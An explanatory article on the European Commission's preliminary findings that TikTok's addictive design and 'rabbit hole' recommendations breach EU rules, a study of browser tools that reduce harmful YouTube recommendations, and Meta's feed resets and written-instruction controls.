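The European Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that a TikTok spokesperson called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless" picture of the platform.

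The Commission drew on TikTok's internal data, published research and interviews with addiction experts, but its public summary doesn't say how much time the tools save, so outsiders can't easily judge whether they have no effect or just too small a one. The Chinese experiment is a good reason to measure the effect directly before requiring a particular remedy. An enforced break may well work better than a friendly reminder, because it stops the feed instead of adding another video to it, but that is also untested here.

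### Why "not interested" may stop working

On 6 November 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings about TikTok's recommender itself. It objects to "rabbit holes", in which TikTok keeps recommending videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image because a user has watched or liked similar ones before (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*).

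Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, choosing ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Officials said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). The Commission attributes this to the algorithm prioritising viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds*).

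In a hypothetical example, someone who lingers on weight-loss videos presses "not interested" on one. The next such video gets 0.60 points for predicted viewing time and loses 0.20 for the button press, leaving 0.40. A cooking video scores 0.35, so the weight-loss video still ranks first. If the person lingers again, predicted viewing time adds more points, and the button press cancels a smaller share of them.

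The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to choose videos, and make its controls easier to reach (Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The first two demands would change the ranking itself. Dropping viewing time means setting its ranking weight to zero, yet it may be one of the most informative signals, because every video produces some viewing time while most produce no like or comment. Without it, the feed would probably match people's tastes less well, at least at first.

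Explicit preferences aren't always safer. Someone with an eating disorder might ask for dieting videos, just as participants in the study by Milli and colleagues were happy to see attacks on the other political side. A feed that follows such requests would still need a limit on repetition.

TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check who is right, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, and TikTok's published evidence doesn't address the findings.

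Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok measures its user tools in its 2025 risk report by how many people adopt them, not by what they achieve. TikTok also supports its rating of the remaining risk with counts of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those counts can't show whether its limits on repetition work, because the limits apply to videos that the rules allow.

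TikTok may have better evidence internally. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which found that the company had kept about 10% of users as a control group, without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. A control group like this leaves some of the people who most need the safeguard without it. A smaller group or a shorter test would reduce that risk.

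The Commission also issued preliminary findings on the protection of minors in July. None of the three sets of preliminary findings it issued that year was final as of November. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services before deciding. It could fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The KIDS Act, a separate proposal from September, would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement when recommending content to children. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation inspired this rule. Its effect would depend heavily on the word "solely", since a company might argue that it complied by adding one small survey term to its ranking score.

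### Changing what YouTube recommends next

People who don't trust a platform's buttons can change their feed with a browser tool. Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak tested whether using such a tool also changes what YouTube recommends afterwards, in *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, a paper from the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media research. They hoped to make the feed safer through the same kind of feedback that apparently undid the sleep campaign.

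Their test accounts were signed out of YouTube, which recognised them by browser cookies. Each account first watched 30 seconds each of about 100 videos, and none, a quarter or half of these videos were harmful. Then, 30 times, it received recommendations and chose one video, usually from near the top of the list. The researchers ran 1,000 accounts for each combination of viewing history, user control and part of the site (the homepage or the Up Next queue beside a video).

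Both controls came from outside YouTube. One sorted all the recommendations by a classifier's estimate of how likely each was to be harmful, and put those most likely to be harmful at the bottom. The other replaced only videos the classifier flagged, using harmless videos picked at random. This table shows the percentage-point change in the harmful share of YouTube's homepage recommendations between the start and the end.

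| Harmful share of earlier viewing | No control | Replacing | Moving down |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2.5 | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| One quarter | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| One half | −1.7 | −2.2 | −3.1 |

Moving videos down clearly worked better. Across both controls and both parts of the site, 4.16% of recommendations were harmful at the end, compared with 4.70% without a control, a relative reduction of about 11%. The controls could help less in the Up Next queue, where under 1% of recommendations were harmful even without them.

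These figures describe what YouTube sent, before the tool altered it. Someone using the replacement tool would have seen no flagged videos, so replacing is better for reducing immediate exposure, even though it did less to change later recommendations. Li and colleagues suggest that random substitutes made YouTube's profile of the user less accurate. A simpler explanation is that replacing changed fewer than a tenth of the videos on a typical homepage, while sorting rearranged the whole page each time and so had more effect on what the account watched.

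When the researchers looked separately at physical harm, sexual content, and hate and harassment, neither control did significantly better than no control on any of them. They attribute the overall improvement to a fall in physical harm, but physical harm also fell steeply for accounts with no control, so that fall isn't evidence that the controls worked.

The improvement lasted all 30 rounds, but the controls stayed on the whole time, so the study can't show what happens when someone turns them off. Recommendations may drift back fairly quickly. In the bot experiments by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, watching about 30 moderate videos was enough to clear far-right recommendations from YouTube's sidebar, and returning to old viewing habits could presumably bring them back just as fast.

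Real users would probably benefit less than the test accounts did, because the accounts chose videos by position, whereas a person who wants a violent video can scroll down to it. The classifier used only titles and descriptions. The researchers also used it both to alter the feed and to count harmful videos, and YouTube's figures on borderline videos may have the same weakness. The researchers did not measure whether the altered page was still worth visiting.

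### Resets and written instructions

*You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes several ways Meta has added for people to correct their feeds. Instagram users can reset their recommendations or use a feature called Your Algorithm to adjust topics in the main feed, in short videos and on the Explore page. On 13 October 2026, Meta announced that Facebook users could describe in their own words what they want to see. A language model interprets the request, and the recommendations can change within the same session.

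Someone could write "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos", which would be hard to express through menus. But Meta says it combines these instructions with its existing signals. An instruction therefore influences the score without setting a firm rule, and the user's later behaviour can counteract its effect.

Suppose, for example, that a user's history gives disaster videos an interest score of 0.50, and the instruction lowers it to 0.10. If each disaster video the user watches to the end adds 0.05, the score is back to 0.50 after eight videos. A firm rule would keep such videos out no matter how many the user watched elsewhere. Meta hasn't published weights like these, so the real process could be much slower or faster.

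A reset has a similar weakness. Instagram starts personalising again from whatever the user does next, and people keep the accounts they follow unless they remove them. Someone who resets the feed to escape dieting videos, but still pauses on them, may gradually get them back. TikTok says its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely.

Trattner argues that behaviour shouldn't override a deliberate request so easily. People finish a video because they enjoy it, are frightened by it or want to check whether it is true, and viewing time can't reliably distinguish these reasons. He proposes that a pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user changes it, while a softer request to "show less" could still adapt. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors similarly recommend complete, permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects, but the guidelines are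 voluntary.

Firm exclusions also carry a risk, because topics overlap. A classifier that treats a flood warning as a disaster video could hide something the user urgently needs. Trattner suggests that the platform should explain how it has interpreted a request, so that the user can correct mistakes, and should still let people search for excluded subjects.

Trattner gives no figures for how many people use Meta's controls or how much their feeds change, and the effect on average exposure depends on both. If 5% of users asked for less of a harmful subject they had been seeing a typical amount of, and the control halved it for them, average exposure would fall by only 2.5%. The fall would be larger if heavily exposed people asked, but people who scroll compulsively may be among the least likely to open the settings.

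Trattner recommends testing whether an excluded topic comes back early and whether "show less" reduces how often a topic appears, relative to a suitable baseline. Meta could do this by applying some users' written instructions immediately and delaying others, chosen at random, for a week. Comparing the two groups' feeds would show how much the instructions changed what people saw, and following both groups for several months would show how long the change lasted despite people's viewing habits.
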